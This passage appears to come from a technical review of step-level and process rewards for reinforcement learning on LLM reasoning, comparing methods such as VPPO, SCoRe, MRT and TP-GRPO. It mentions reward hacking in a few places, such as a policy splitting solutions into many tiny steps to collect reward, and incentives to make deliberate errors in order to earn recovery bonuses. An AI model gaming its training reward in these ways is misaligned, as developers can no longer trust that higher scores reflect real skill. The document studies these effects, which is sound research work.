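Some methods combine all the marks into one number. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that finds the first mistake in each failed solution and calculates what share of the steps came before it. The larger the share, the higher the reward for the whole solution. Correct solutions always get 1, so the scheme never penalizes a mistake in a solution that ends up correct. But if the solution fails, repairing the first mistake doesn't raise the reward. If a model makes a mistake at step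 2 of 10, repairs it, and then fails at the last step, the share is 10%, compared with 90% if its only mistake is at the last step.

When a program adds step marks to an outcome reward, their effect also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. Suppose the program subtracts 0.5 from the GRPO advantage of every step that the scorer rejects. In a group of eight:

| Correct solutions | Rejected step in a correct solution | Rejected step in a failed solution |
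|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 → +2.15 | −0.38 → −0.88 |
| 4 | +1.00 → +0.50 | −1.00 → −1.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 → −0.12 | −2.65 → −3.15 |

If the scorer wrongly rejects a repair in a correct solution, training discourages that repair on the easy problem but not on the hard one, where the one successful repair keeps most of its advantage. But seven of the eight solutions to the hard problem fail, and any sound repairs in them now receive more than twice the penalty. The net effect therefore depends on how often sound repairs occur in solutions that later fail for another reason.

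Discouraging a mistake is also different from discouraging its repair. A policy can repair a mistake only once the mistake is in the text, so the effect on repair depends on whether it gets more credit than the alternatives at that point. Suppose the policy repairs a mistake 20% of the time and builds on it 80% of the time. If a scorer gives both continuations −1, neither is better than average, and the expected update leaves the 20% unchanged. A first-error rule can therefore make mistakes rarer without making the policy less likely to repair those that remain. Because the rule provides no guidance after the mistake, any incentive to repair it has to come from the outcome reward.

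This neutrality no longer holds if repairs take longer. Suppose every step after a mistake carries a penalty of 0.1 and training adds up the penalties. A repair that takes six more steps has a total penalty of 0.6, while accepting the wrong answer after two more steps has a penalty of 0.2. With an outcome reward of 1, a repair is worth attempting only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. Difficult repairs would often fall below that threshold.

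A harsh scorer could also rate an open admission of error below a fluent continuation of the same mistake, so training would directly favour the continuation. Because one network produces all the text, repeated penalties for phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" might make them less likely even where the scorer would not penalise them.

Rewarding only new progress also undervalues repairs. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives a step credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous high. If confidence rises to 0.6, falls to 0.2 after a mistake, and recovers to 0.5 when the model identifies the mistake, the recovery earns nothing. The method uses these scores to divide a length penalty among the steps, so the step that identifies the mistake would probably receive a larger share of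 the penalty than one that raises confidence to a new high.

### Does the policy correct itself less?

For mathematical reasoning, writers mostly assert the link between dense rewards and lost self-correction without measuring how many mistakes a policy repairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is an example. It states that self-correction would not emerge if rewards for each step "micromanage the reasoning process", and it includes this among the reasons why DeepSeek-R1 did without a process reward model. DeepSeek's own account is different. It tried such models early in R1's development, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning them:

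- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling is difficult to scale up.
- A trained reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but their benefits in large training runs were too small to justify the extra computation. It does not list lost self-correction among its reasons for not using them. The closest it comes is explaining that it skipped fine-tuning on human-written reasoning before training R1-Zero because it suspected that human-defined patterns might limit exploration. It also cautions that its failed attempts don't prove that process reward models can't work. The textbook *Deep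 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) doesn't mention self-correction either, and names expensive labels and reward hacking as the weaknesses of process rewards.

The clearest measured fall in backtracking comes from a reward for shorter solutions. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10% of reasoning behaviours as solutions became shorter, while verification and the other behaviours stayed roughly stable. The researchers interpret this as a loss of unnecessary backtracking, which is plausible because reflection often merely confirms an answer. However, the measurement doesn't separate useful backtracking from unnecessary backtracking, and a length reward judges whole solutions rather than steps. The result does show that a reward can greatly reduce one form of exploration within a solution while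 leaving others intact.

*REA-RL* (2025) tries to prevent a similar loss. Because a length reward might favour short answers without reflection, it penalizes solutions in which words such as "wait", "check" and "but" are unusually rare. The penalty applies only when their frequency is below the 20th percentile of the training data, which limits the incentive to add more of them than necessary. However, it still measures how often these words appear rather than how often the model corrects a mistake.

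The most relevant comparison, *R2-Write* (2026), found the opposite of suppression, but in writing tasks. It trained models with and without a process reward for reflection and revision, then checked whether each reflection identified a real problem, whether the suggested change suited the task, and whether the final text included it. The process reward substantially improved these scores and made the reasoning 20% shorter. A dense reward can therefore reduce the amount of reflection while improving its quality, at least if it is designed for that purpose. The result provides little evidence about the effect of a mathematics scorer that marks repairs as errors.

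*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns of the opposite effect, that feedback on each step can produce overly long chains of reasoning unless something limits the whole solution. The warning comes from a review of earlier work rather than an experiment, but it fits the fact that a sum of positive step scores favours more steps.

### Outcome rewards can have the same effect

A loss of self-correction isn't enough to show that dense rewards caused it, because training on final answers alone can also remove self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, observed this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their models attempted each problem twice. Between attempts, the researchers told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found, without revealing whether the answer was right.

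Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the difference between them didn't grow, because the policy soon learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time. They explain that a policy can score equally well on the training problems by learning to improve its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and repeat it. The reward doesn't favour learning to improve, even though that strategy should work better on new problems.

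This differs from R1-Zero, whose reflection grew under an outcome reward. R1-Zero wrote one continuous chain of reasoning and could revise it before committing to an answer. Kumar and colleagues asked for a complete answer and then a revision, so the policy could gain more by improving the first attempt. Dense rewards might still make the problem worse, for example by improving the first attempt faster, which would leave the policy fewer mistakes to practise correcting. Showing this would require a comparison with a policy trained only on outcome rewards.

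### An experiment that would test the link

A fair test would train copies of one policy on the same problems, with the same number of updates and several random seeds, and change only the reward:

| Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Shows how repair changes without step marks |
| Outcome plus step marks that reject everything after the first mistake | Tests the suspected cause |
| Outcome plus step marks that follow the error-cessation rule | Tests whether accepting repairs prevents the loss |
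| Outcome plus the first-error marks, shuffled among the steps | Shows the effect of adding marks that carry no information about steps |

Each trained policy would then continue partial solutions that contain a known mistake, and the researchers would count how many continuations reach the correct answer. If low marks for repairs cause the suppression, the policy trained with first-error marks should repair fewer mistakes than the outcome-only policy, while the one trained with the cessation rule should not. If shuffled marks reduce repairs just as much, the cause is more likely to be noise. Repeating the experiment with summed and per-step credit would show whether the way marks are converted into credit matters as much as the scorer.

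A test needs only about 1,250 independent partial solutions per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repair rate from 30% to 25%.

The test needs a shared set of mistakes as well as each policy's own, because the two can give opposite results. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples of correction made it better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but much worse at correcting its own.

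### Would accuracy on hard problems fall?

Even if a dense reward makes repairs rarer, accuracy may still rise. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake on a share m of problems and repairs a share ρ of those mistakes. If it solves all the other problems, its accuracy is

1 − m(1 − ρ)

With m = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, accuracy is 40%. If training reduces ρ to 0.1 but also reduces m to 0.6, accuracy rises to 46%. If ρ falls to 0.1 but m falls only to 0.7, accuracy drops to 37%. A dense reward can therefore damage self-correction without lowering accuracy, as long as it prevents enough mistakes, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether self-correction has suffered.

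Several dense rewards, including PURE and PACR, produced higher average scores than outcome rewards alone. These gains make a large, general loss of accuracy unlikely, but averages over several benchmarks could hide a loss on the hardest problems.

*Thyme* (2025) reports that adding a process reward lowered the average score of a model that reasons about images from 63.6% to 62.9%. Four of the seven scores fell, two rose and one stayed the same. This is weak evidence that dense rewards suppress self-correction, because the comparison did not measure self-correction. The reward also came from another model's single rating of the whole chain of reasoning, so it did not distinguish one step from another, and it applied only when the answer was correct.

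How much accuracy a model would lose without self-correction depends on when its repairs happen. *First Try Matters* found little gain from reflection after the first candidate answer, so losing that reflection would reduce accuracy little. The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on earlier repairs, whose contribution remains unmeasured.

### Rewards that pay for correction

Designers can also reward correction directly. SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed after ordinary training failed, does so in two stages. In the first, it rewards a correct second answer while holding the first attempt close to the original model's. The policy can't simply perfect its first attempt, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second attempt also gets the bonus

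b = α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers, each 0 or 1, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The bonus rewards correcting a wrong answer more than repeating an answer, and heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. But a wrong answer followed by a right one then earns more than two right answers. If training credits the first attempt with the total reward, the policy could gain by making the first answer wrong. Potential-based shaping would remove that incentive by also adding αr₁ to the first attempt's reward, so that the two extra rewards sum to αr₂. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited the bonus,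 since first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without it, up from 52.6% before training.

The results on MATH, for the Gemini 1.5 Flash model, were:

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of that improvement came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it corrected a mistake rose by only 1.2 points, although it also had fewer mistakes to correct. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, a different Gemini model improved more clearly at correcting mistakes, with the share of problems it corrected rising from 7.9% to 15.2%.

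Without the bonus, the gain from the second attempt on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.6, a difference of only nine problems on the 500-problem test. Leaving out the first stage reduced the gain to 2.2 points. Both parts probably help, but the experiment can't show that the bonus is essential.

An outcome reward can also train correction if each flawed solution becomes a new problem. In *Multi-Layer GRPO*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model with ordinary GRPO, then show it its own solutions and apply GRPO again to the revisions, discarding cases in which no revision reaches the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.9% on MATH after ordinary GRPO and 90.4% after both rounds. But asking the model to recheck its work had already raised accuracy to 87.5% before it trained on the revisions (under an unusual scoring rule that sometimes gives half credit), so the second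 round added only 2.9 points. This suggests that ordinary GRPO left the model with considerable ability to correct itself.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) applies an idea like SCoRe's bonus within a single chain of reasoning. The method cuts the chain off at several checkpoints and checks the answer at each one. It adds a reward when further reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, and subtracts the same amount when the reverse happens. A correct answer also earns the ordinary reward at every checkpoint, so as long as the weight on changes is below 1, a chain that is right from the start gets more reward than one that makes a mistake and repairs it. The method doesn't need a step scorer, but it can only detect repairs that change the answer between two checkpoints.

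Creative writing has no answer to check, so OPERA, a method by Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), uses a reference response instead. A reflection step counts as productive if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and makes the reference response more probable. If n steps are productive, the reflection reward is

R = tanh(n/τ)

where τ controls how quickly the reward levels off. With τ = 3, one productive step earns 0.32, three earn 0.76 and six earn 0.96. The policy therefore gains little from adding many more reflections. A second reward compares complete outputs in a group by how probable each one makes the reference response. For mathematics problems, OPERA keeps an ordinary outcome reward.

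The reflection reward did not work well alone. On a creative writing benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 71.9 after fine-tuning and 72.9 after training with both rewards. With only the reflection reward, it scored 68.6, a drop that Jiang and colleagues attribute to superficial overthinking. Removing the reflection reward also lowered scores, most clearly on a test of writing to particular requirements (from 49.8 to 41.6), but made no difference on a text-completion test.

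OPERA rewards reflection that seems useful, which isn't quite the same as self-correction. A step can make the reference response more probable without correcting an error, and a correction that doesn't use one of the listed phrases gets no reward. The reward also counts rises in probability but ignores falls, so a policy could in principle get more reward by making errors and then recovering. The reward levels off, which limits this gain but doesn't remove the incentive.

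## Where dense rewards help exploration, and what they cost

Some dense rewards may discourage repairs, but others can help a policy explore. When every solution in a group fails, an outcome reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a dense reward can still distinguish better failures from worse ones. The policy can then build on partial successes until it reaches a complete one. However, judging partial solutions takes computation that could be used for additional ordinary training.

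### Partial credit on one hard problem

One of the largest reported effects comes from Clay and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 51 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 67. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

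For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters read each solution and looked for five milestones:

| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starts a valid algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds the correct relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs for at least one relation | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the duplicate at (0, 0) | 0.25 |

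Later milestones earned more so that the policy wouldn't settle for the easy ones. The correct answer earned 1, and the near miss, 118, earned 0.6. Solutions lost 0.3 if they went in circles without reaching the answer, and 0.5 if they didn't box an answer.

The researchers trained three versions of the model and measured success on the same problem with 128 samples:

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
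|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the dense reward, the unmodified model also found valid approaches other than the one used for fine-tuning, so the reward did not just guide it through a predetermined solution.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. The AIME result supports a weaker claim, because a success rate of 3.9% is not especially low. At that rate, about 27% of groups of eight solutions would include at least one correct one, so an outcome reward would sometimes have a success to reinforce. Qwen2-7B, which started the film-quotation task at a similar rate, reached 99.9% with an outcome reward alone. The dense reward made learning faster on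 the AIME problem, but a longer run with the outcome reward might have worked too.

The quotation task gives better evidence about rare behaviours. The dense reward was higher when fewer single-character edits were needed to turn the output into the target line. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to 10.0% with the outcome reward and to 48.8% with the dense one. Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.3% to 0.7% and 7.0%, respectively. Qwen3-8B started at zero and stayed there with both rewards. Partial credit can make a rare behaviour easier to learn, but it did not help when the model never produced the target.

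The AIME model that had learned to avoid the answer shows one way partial credit can fail. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a solution can earn without the correct answer, because it collected nearly all the partial credit but never gave that answer. Once almost every solution earns 0.6, the rewards barely differ, so they give little signal for improving the policy.

This is a favourable case for dense rewards. The researchers trained and tested on one problem, and the judge had been told in advance which parts a good solution should contain. The milestones also add up to one reward for the whole solution, so a policy that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches 117 still gets a reward of 1. The experiment shows the value of partial credit, but a reward that penalises each mistake could have a different effect.

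### Rewarding the correct start of a failed solution

Verifiable prefix policy optimization (VPPO), the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses a process reward model only to find the first error in each failed solution, then rewards the steps before that error. It doesn't need a list of milestones for each problem.

Failed solutions often begin with correct steps worth rewarding. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these correct openings averaged 34% of the solution. The researchers also restarted the model from such openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. On eight problems, all 32 full attempts failed but at least one opening led to a correct answer. On one problem, at least one full attempt succeeded but no opening led to a correct answer. This comparison favours the openings, because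 each one got 32 continuations, which could add up to about a thousand extra attempts per problem.

Under VPPO, a correct solution earns 1 at the end. A failed solution earns α, usually 0.5, at the end of its correct opening. Each token gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so tokens in the opening get 0.5 and those from the error onward get 0. The program then subtracts the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the rewarded opening makes up a third of every failed solution in a group of eight, the advantages are:

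| Correct solutions | Correct solution | Failed solution, opening | Failed solution, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.73 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| 4 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.90 |

With VPPO, the policy can learn from a group with no correct solutions, which would give no update under GRPO. VPPO encourages correct openings on hard problems but discourages them on easy ones, where complete solutions are common. For Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained further after pretraining, the researchers raised any negative advantage in the opening to zero.

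Under VPPO, as under other first-error rules, the only incentive to repair a mistake comes from the final answer. If a solution repairs a mistake and reaches the correct answer, every step gets the same advantage, because VPPO doesn't check correct solutions for errors. If a solution makes a mistake at step 2, repairs it, and then fails at step 9, every step from step 2 onward gets the lower advantage, including the repair.

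The detector also makes errors. On 1,700 failed solutions with human labels, it found the exact first error 63% of the time. It stopped too early in 25% of cases, too late in 7%, and found no error in 4.5%. The researchers consider an early stop harmless because the reward still goes only to correct steps. It is harmless compared with GRPO, which would have penalized the whole solution, but the policy still gets no credit for the correct steps that the detector missed.

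#### The theorem

A theorem in the paper shows how rewarding openings could help. Suppose a solution has H steps, each with two options, and only one complete path is correct. A policy that starts by choosing at random has a 1 in 2^H chance of finding that path, and it learns nothing from an outcome reward until it finds it.

VPPO's reward lets the policy learn the path one step at a time. Half of the first samples get the first step right, so the policy soon learns to choose it. It then reaches the second step more often and learns that too. If η is the learning rate and ε is the allowed failure rate, the expected numbers of samples are:

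outcome reward: at least on the order of 2^H / (ηH)

VPPO: at most on the order of (H / (ηα)) · ln(H/ε)

The number of samples grows exponentially with H for the outcome reward, but only slightly faster than linearly for VPPO. Wolf and colleagues found a similar advantage for reflection that identifies the earliest error. In their model, the policy uses the error's location while solving a problem, whereas VPPO uses it during training.

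The proof assumes that the detector is always right and that a policy can never recover from a wrong step. The theorem gives a good reason to expect better exploration across solutions, but it can't show whether VPPO preserves exploration within a solution, because the second assumption rules out self-correction.

#### The results

In practice the gains were much smaller than the theorem might suggest. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, and pass@1 and pass@128 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME combined. Each cell compares GRPO with VPPO:

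| Starting model | Average accuracy | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% → 35.4% | 15.4% → 17.4% | 49.9% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% → 38.0% | 19.1% → 20.5% | 53.3% → 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% → 44.8% | 28.1% → 29.5% | 68.1% → 70.6% |

Part of VPPO's gain in accuracy over GRPO comes from not dividing by the standard deviation. Removing that division from GRPO as well reduced VPPO's lead from 1.4–1.9 points to 1.0–1.5. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the remaining lead comes from a single competition.

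The pass@128 results, which are more relevant to exploration, suggest that VPPO can improve single-attempt accuracy without narrowing the range of problems a policy can solve, which was the concern in the dispute over pass@k. A method that trains directly for pass@k scored similarly to VPPO at k = 128 but had lower pass@1. But the two competitions have only 60 problems in total, so VPPO's gains at k = 128 are one to four problems. For Qwen3-4B, VPPO was slightly behind GRPO at k = 8 and k = 16.

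Two other methods that used step scores did worse than GRPO on both base models. One mixed the average step score into the reward for the whole solution, and the other rewarded failed solutions according to their share of correct steps. Both gave every token in a solution the same advantage, so how a method assigns credit seems to matter as much as having step scores.

VPPO is also prone to reward hacking. When the reward covered the whole correct opening, the policy learned to split its work into many tiny numbered steps. In one example it used 26 steps for a problem that otherwise took four. Withholding the reward from the last part of each opening limited this and raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

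### Rewarding progress between attempts

VPPO mainly affects which solutions a policy begins. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), which rewards useful exploration within a single solution. MRT divides a chain of reasoning into episodes wherever words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupt the line of thought. An episode might be a new approach, a check or a correction.

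After each episode, the program tells the model that its time is up and samples several final answers. If J(c) is the success rate when the model has to answer immediately after text c, the progress made by an episode z is

progress = J(c + z) − J(c)

This resembles the change in prefix value, except that the model can't reason any further before it answers. An invented example shows the effect:

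| Episode | Success rate if the model answers now | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.2 | |
| The first approach gives a plausible answer | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| A faulty check casts doubt on a correct step | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A new approach resolves the doubt | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| "Wait" introduces a repeat of the same result | 0.8 | 0 |

A progress reward is highest for the recovery and zero for the empty reflection. But it can undervalue a failed attempt that rules out a bad approach, because the attempt may improve the model's chances if it keeps reasoning, even when it doesn't improve the answer the model could give immediately.

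Qu and colleagues developed the method after studying a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When its solutions had 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each one. When they had 41 to 45, later episodes often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Stopping early and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better. The researchers describe the problem as regret, the gap between the model's success rate and the best achievable rate, added up over the episodes. Rewarding progress is a practical substitute for minimizing regret, since nobody knows the best achievable rate.

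The reinforcement learning version cuts a solution off after a random number of episodes instead of scoring every episode separately. It then samples some outputs that answer immediately and some that keep reasoning. If two of four immediate answers and all four continued solutions are correct, GRPO's formula gives the continued solutions an average advantage of +0.58 and the immediate answers −0.58, so training favours further reasoning at that point. Training favours neither kind if both succeed equally often.

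On five mathematics benchmarks, MRT did slightly better than GRPO:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

This is two to three times the gain from GRPO, as Qu and colleagues report, but only about one point more because GRPO gained so little. The token savings are more substantial, since GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens for the same performance. A plain length penalty lowered DeepScaleR's average to 50.8%. MRT therefore seems to remove some unproductive reasoning without the loss of accuracy that a length penalty causes.

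The researchers also tested MRT on explicit backtracking. Llama 3.1 models learned to write a solution, identify the step where it went wrong and resume from there. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT. This is some of the best evidence that a dense reward and self-correction can work together. The main experiments also allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, which leaves plenty of room for repairs. But the backtracking format requires a revision, so the test can't show whether a model would choose to revise. The researchers also didn't measure how often the models repaired their mistakes.

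MRT uses more computation in training than GRPO because it samples extra answers from partial solutions. Qu and colleagues expect MRT to beat GRPO even with equal computation, but they leave that comparison to future work.

### The cost of estimating step values

Singh and colleagues did make this comparison for a different dense reward. They trained six Qwen and Llama models of up to 4 billion parameters in 1,668 runs. To compute their Monte-Carlo reward, they cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut and counted how many reached the correct answer. This count gives an estimate of the value of the solution up to that cut, and each segment gets credit for the change in the estimate.

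After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the Monte-Carlo reward than with an outcome reward alone. But it was 14.3 points less accurate with the same number of generated tokens, and 7.8 points less accurate with the same GPU time.

The reversal happens because continuations use most of the tokens. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average half as long as a full solution. With n cuts and k continuations from each, the program generates the equivalent of about kn/2 extra solutions for every solution it trains on. Five cuts with four continuations each add the equivalent of ten solutions, so continuations should account for 10/11 of all tokens, or 91%, which is what Singh and colleagues measured. A budget of 12.25 million tokens was therefore enough for 584 updates with the outcome reward but only 50 with the Monte-Carlo reward.

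Using fewer continuations helps. They repeated the experiment with 12 new random seeds and found these differences from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

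One continuation per cut was about as useful as four because the randomness of the continuations accounts for only 4% of the update's mean square. The losses are smaller for equal GPU time because a GPU can generate continuations in large batches and the program never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, a run took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours with the outcome reward.

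In another study, Singh and colleagues allowed longer solutions and gave each dense reward as much training time as GRPO. The Monte-Carlo reward with four continuations trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one continuation it trailed by 1.1 points, too small a difference to rule out a tie. Training on the continuations instead of discarding them left the model 5.2 points behind GRPO because it made updates much slower.

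A small predictor can replace the continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. Using it as a baseline for the outcome reward raised the score by 0.7 points for equal tokens. But fitting it added almost a quarter to the training time, and for equal time it lowered the score by 0.7 points.

These results are strong evidence against this kind of Monte-Carlo reward, at least for small models, but they don't show that all dense rewards take too much compute. VPPO's detector only reads a solution, which takes much less compute than generating new ones. It made each training step take about 1.1 times as long, not counting the time spent training the detector. Sampling takes even more compute if a long solution has to be continued from every step. With 100 steps and one continuation from each, the continuations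 would take as many tokens as 50 full solutions.

The experiments also gave the models little room to correct themselves. The Qwen3 models ran in non-thinking mode, without a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and solutions were limited to 380 or 768 tokens. The shorter limit cut off 73% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's initial solutions, so part of what the model learned was to finish in time. Both limits are far shorter than the AIME solutions that Kang and colleagues studied. If a dense reward made long solutions better or worse at recovering from mistakes, these runs probably wouldn't show it.

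### Too much weight on step rewards

A dense reward can also lower accuracy if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate study, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 32 updates with a Monte-Carlo reward added to the usual advantage. Accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO when the weight was 1 or less, but ended 12.4 points lower when the weight was 5.

In the runs with the high weight, entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, which suggests more exploration, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The reward probably still identified the right steps, because the step-level part of the update pointed almost exactly in the direction that should have improved accuracy. Accuracy more likely fell because training changed the policy too much, moving it about 30 times as far from its starting point as training with a low weight did.

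VPPO showed a milder version of this. With rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for correct openings, Qwen3-4B-Base had almost the same average accuracy, about 35.4%. At 0.9, accuracy fell to 33.0%, slightly below GRPO, but pass@128 on the AIME was still 54.8%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO. When a good start earns nearly as much reward as a correct answer, the policy may keep a wide range of approaches but have less incentive to complete them.

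### Choosing problems near 50% success

A training program can also improve each update by selecting which problems to use, rather than by scoring steps. GRPO's updates are largest for problems that the policy solves about half the time, so Singh and colleagues tested a filter that selects for them. The filter draws 24 problems and uses the policy's internal activations to predict its success rate on each. The policy then trains on the six problems with predicted rates closest to 50% and two others chosen at random. To make the predictions, the policy has to read the problems but doesn't have to generate any solutions.

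With equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With equal GPU time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The filter also helped with new random seeds and on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used. Choosing at random from the same 24 problems did not help. DAPO's method of discarding uniform groups lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in tests on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, because the discarded solutions used part of the budget.

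The other four models did not improve significantly with the same pool of problems. The filter increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, so avoiding uniform groups does not seem to explain which models improved, and average difficulty was a better predictor. The filter generally helped when the predicted success rate of the 24 problems averaged below 50%, where choosing those closest to 50% meant choosing easier ones. When the average was above 50%, the filter chose harder problems and accuracy did not improve.

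Singh and colleagues formed this explanation after seeing some of the results, then tested it with six predictions they had fixed in advance. Five were correct. In the two most direct tests, they kept the model and the pool of problems the same but aimed the filter at a 25% success rate, which removed the gain for both models. The incorrect prediction was that Llama-3.2-1B would improve, so the benefit has appeared only in Qwen models.

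Most of the filter's benefit is faster learning early in training. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with about a fifth fewer tokens, but when Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long, the filter's lead over GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on that model gave the same accuracy as the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO came within half a point of the filter with a learning rate that started at double the usual value and then fell to zero. Changing the learning rate takes no extra compute, so a new reward or filter should have to beat well-tuned GRPO.

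## A process reward that grows with the success rate: TP-GRPO

A policy that rarely solves a problem needs to try approaches that may fail, but once it solves the problem every time, it can drop its usual detours. He, Mu and colleagues (2025) build this idea into a process reward in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*. They warn that too much emphasis on process rewards may impair trial and error, reflection and self-correction. Their method, TP-GRPO (GRPO with thought-level process rewards), therefore makes the penalty for a wrong step proportional to the group success rate and does not penalize steps that repair a mistake.

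### How the judge finds mistakes

TP-GRPO uses an ordinary language model as its judge, Qwen3-32B in the main experiments, without training it for the task. The judge looks for mistakes that the policy has already identified. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, a later passage usually points out the mistake and explains it. Asking the judge whether each step is right would require it to more or less solve the problem itself, which it may not be able to do.

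The policies are small Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from R1. They write a long chain of reasoning, including false starts, followed by a short write-up of the reasoning that led to the answer. TP-GRPO scores only the long part. The judge first groups neighbouring sentences into steps that each have one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. For a correct solution, the procedure continues as follows:

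1. The judge lists every passage in which the policy discovers a specific error. It ignores checks that only confirm a result.
2. It traces each of these errors back to the earliest step responsible.
3. The program keeps only the earliest of these steps, together with the last passage that traces back to it. Everything between them forms the error span.
4. The judge labels each step in the span as incorrect, reflection or correct. A step is incorrect if it contains a mistake, or if it builds on one without correcting it or starting a sound new approach.

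During training, TP-GRPO labels reflection as correct. The labels closely resemble the error-propagation and error-cessation rules that Yang and colleagues proposed for process reward models. In the average-speed example, the judge should find the admission of error in step 4, trace the error to step 2, and label only steps 2 and 3 incorrect. TP-GRPO therefore penalizes mistaken attempts but not a switch from one sound method to another, because such a switch contains no error for the judge to find.

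The judge will miss some mistakes. The program keeps only one error span, so it doesn't penalize a second, unrelated mistake later in the same solution. A mistake also goes unpenalized if the policy fixes it without comment or a later mistake cancels it. These omissions weaken the penalty but don't penalize good steps.

The reward doesn't directly encourage the policy to correct its mistakes without admitting them, because the penalty applies only to tokens in the wrong turn, which come before the admission. The tokens that admit the mistake get the same advantage whether or not the judge detects the admission.

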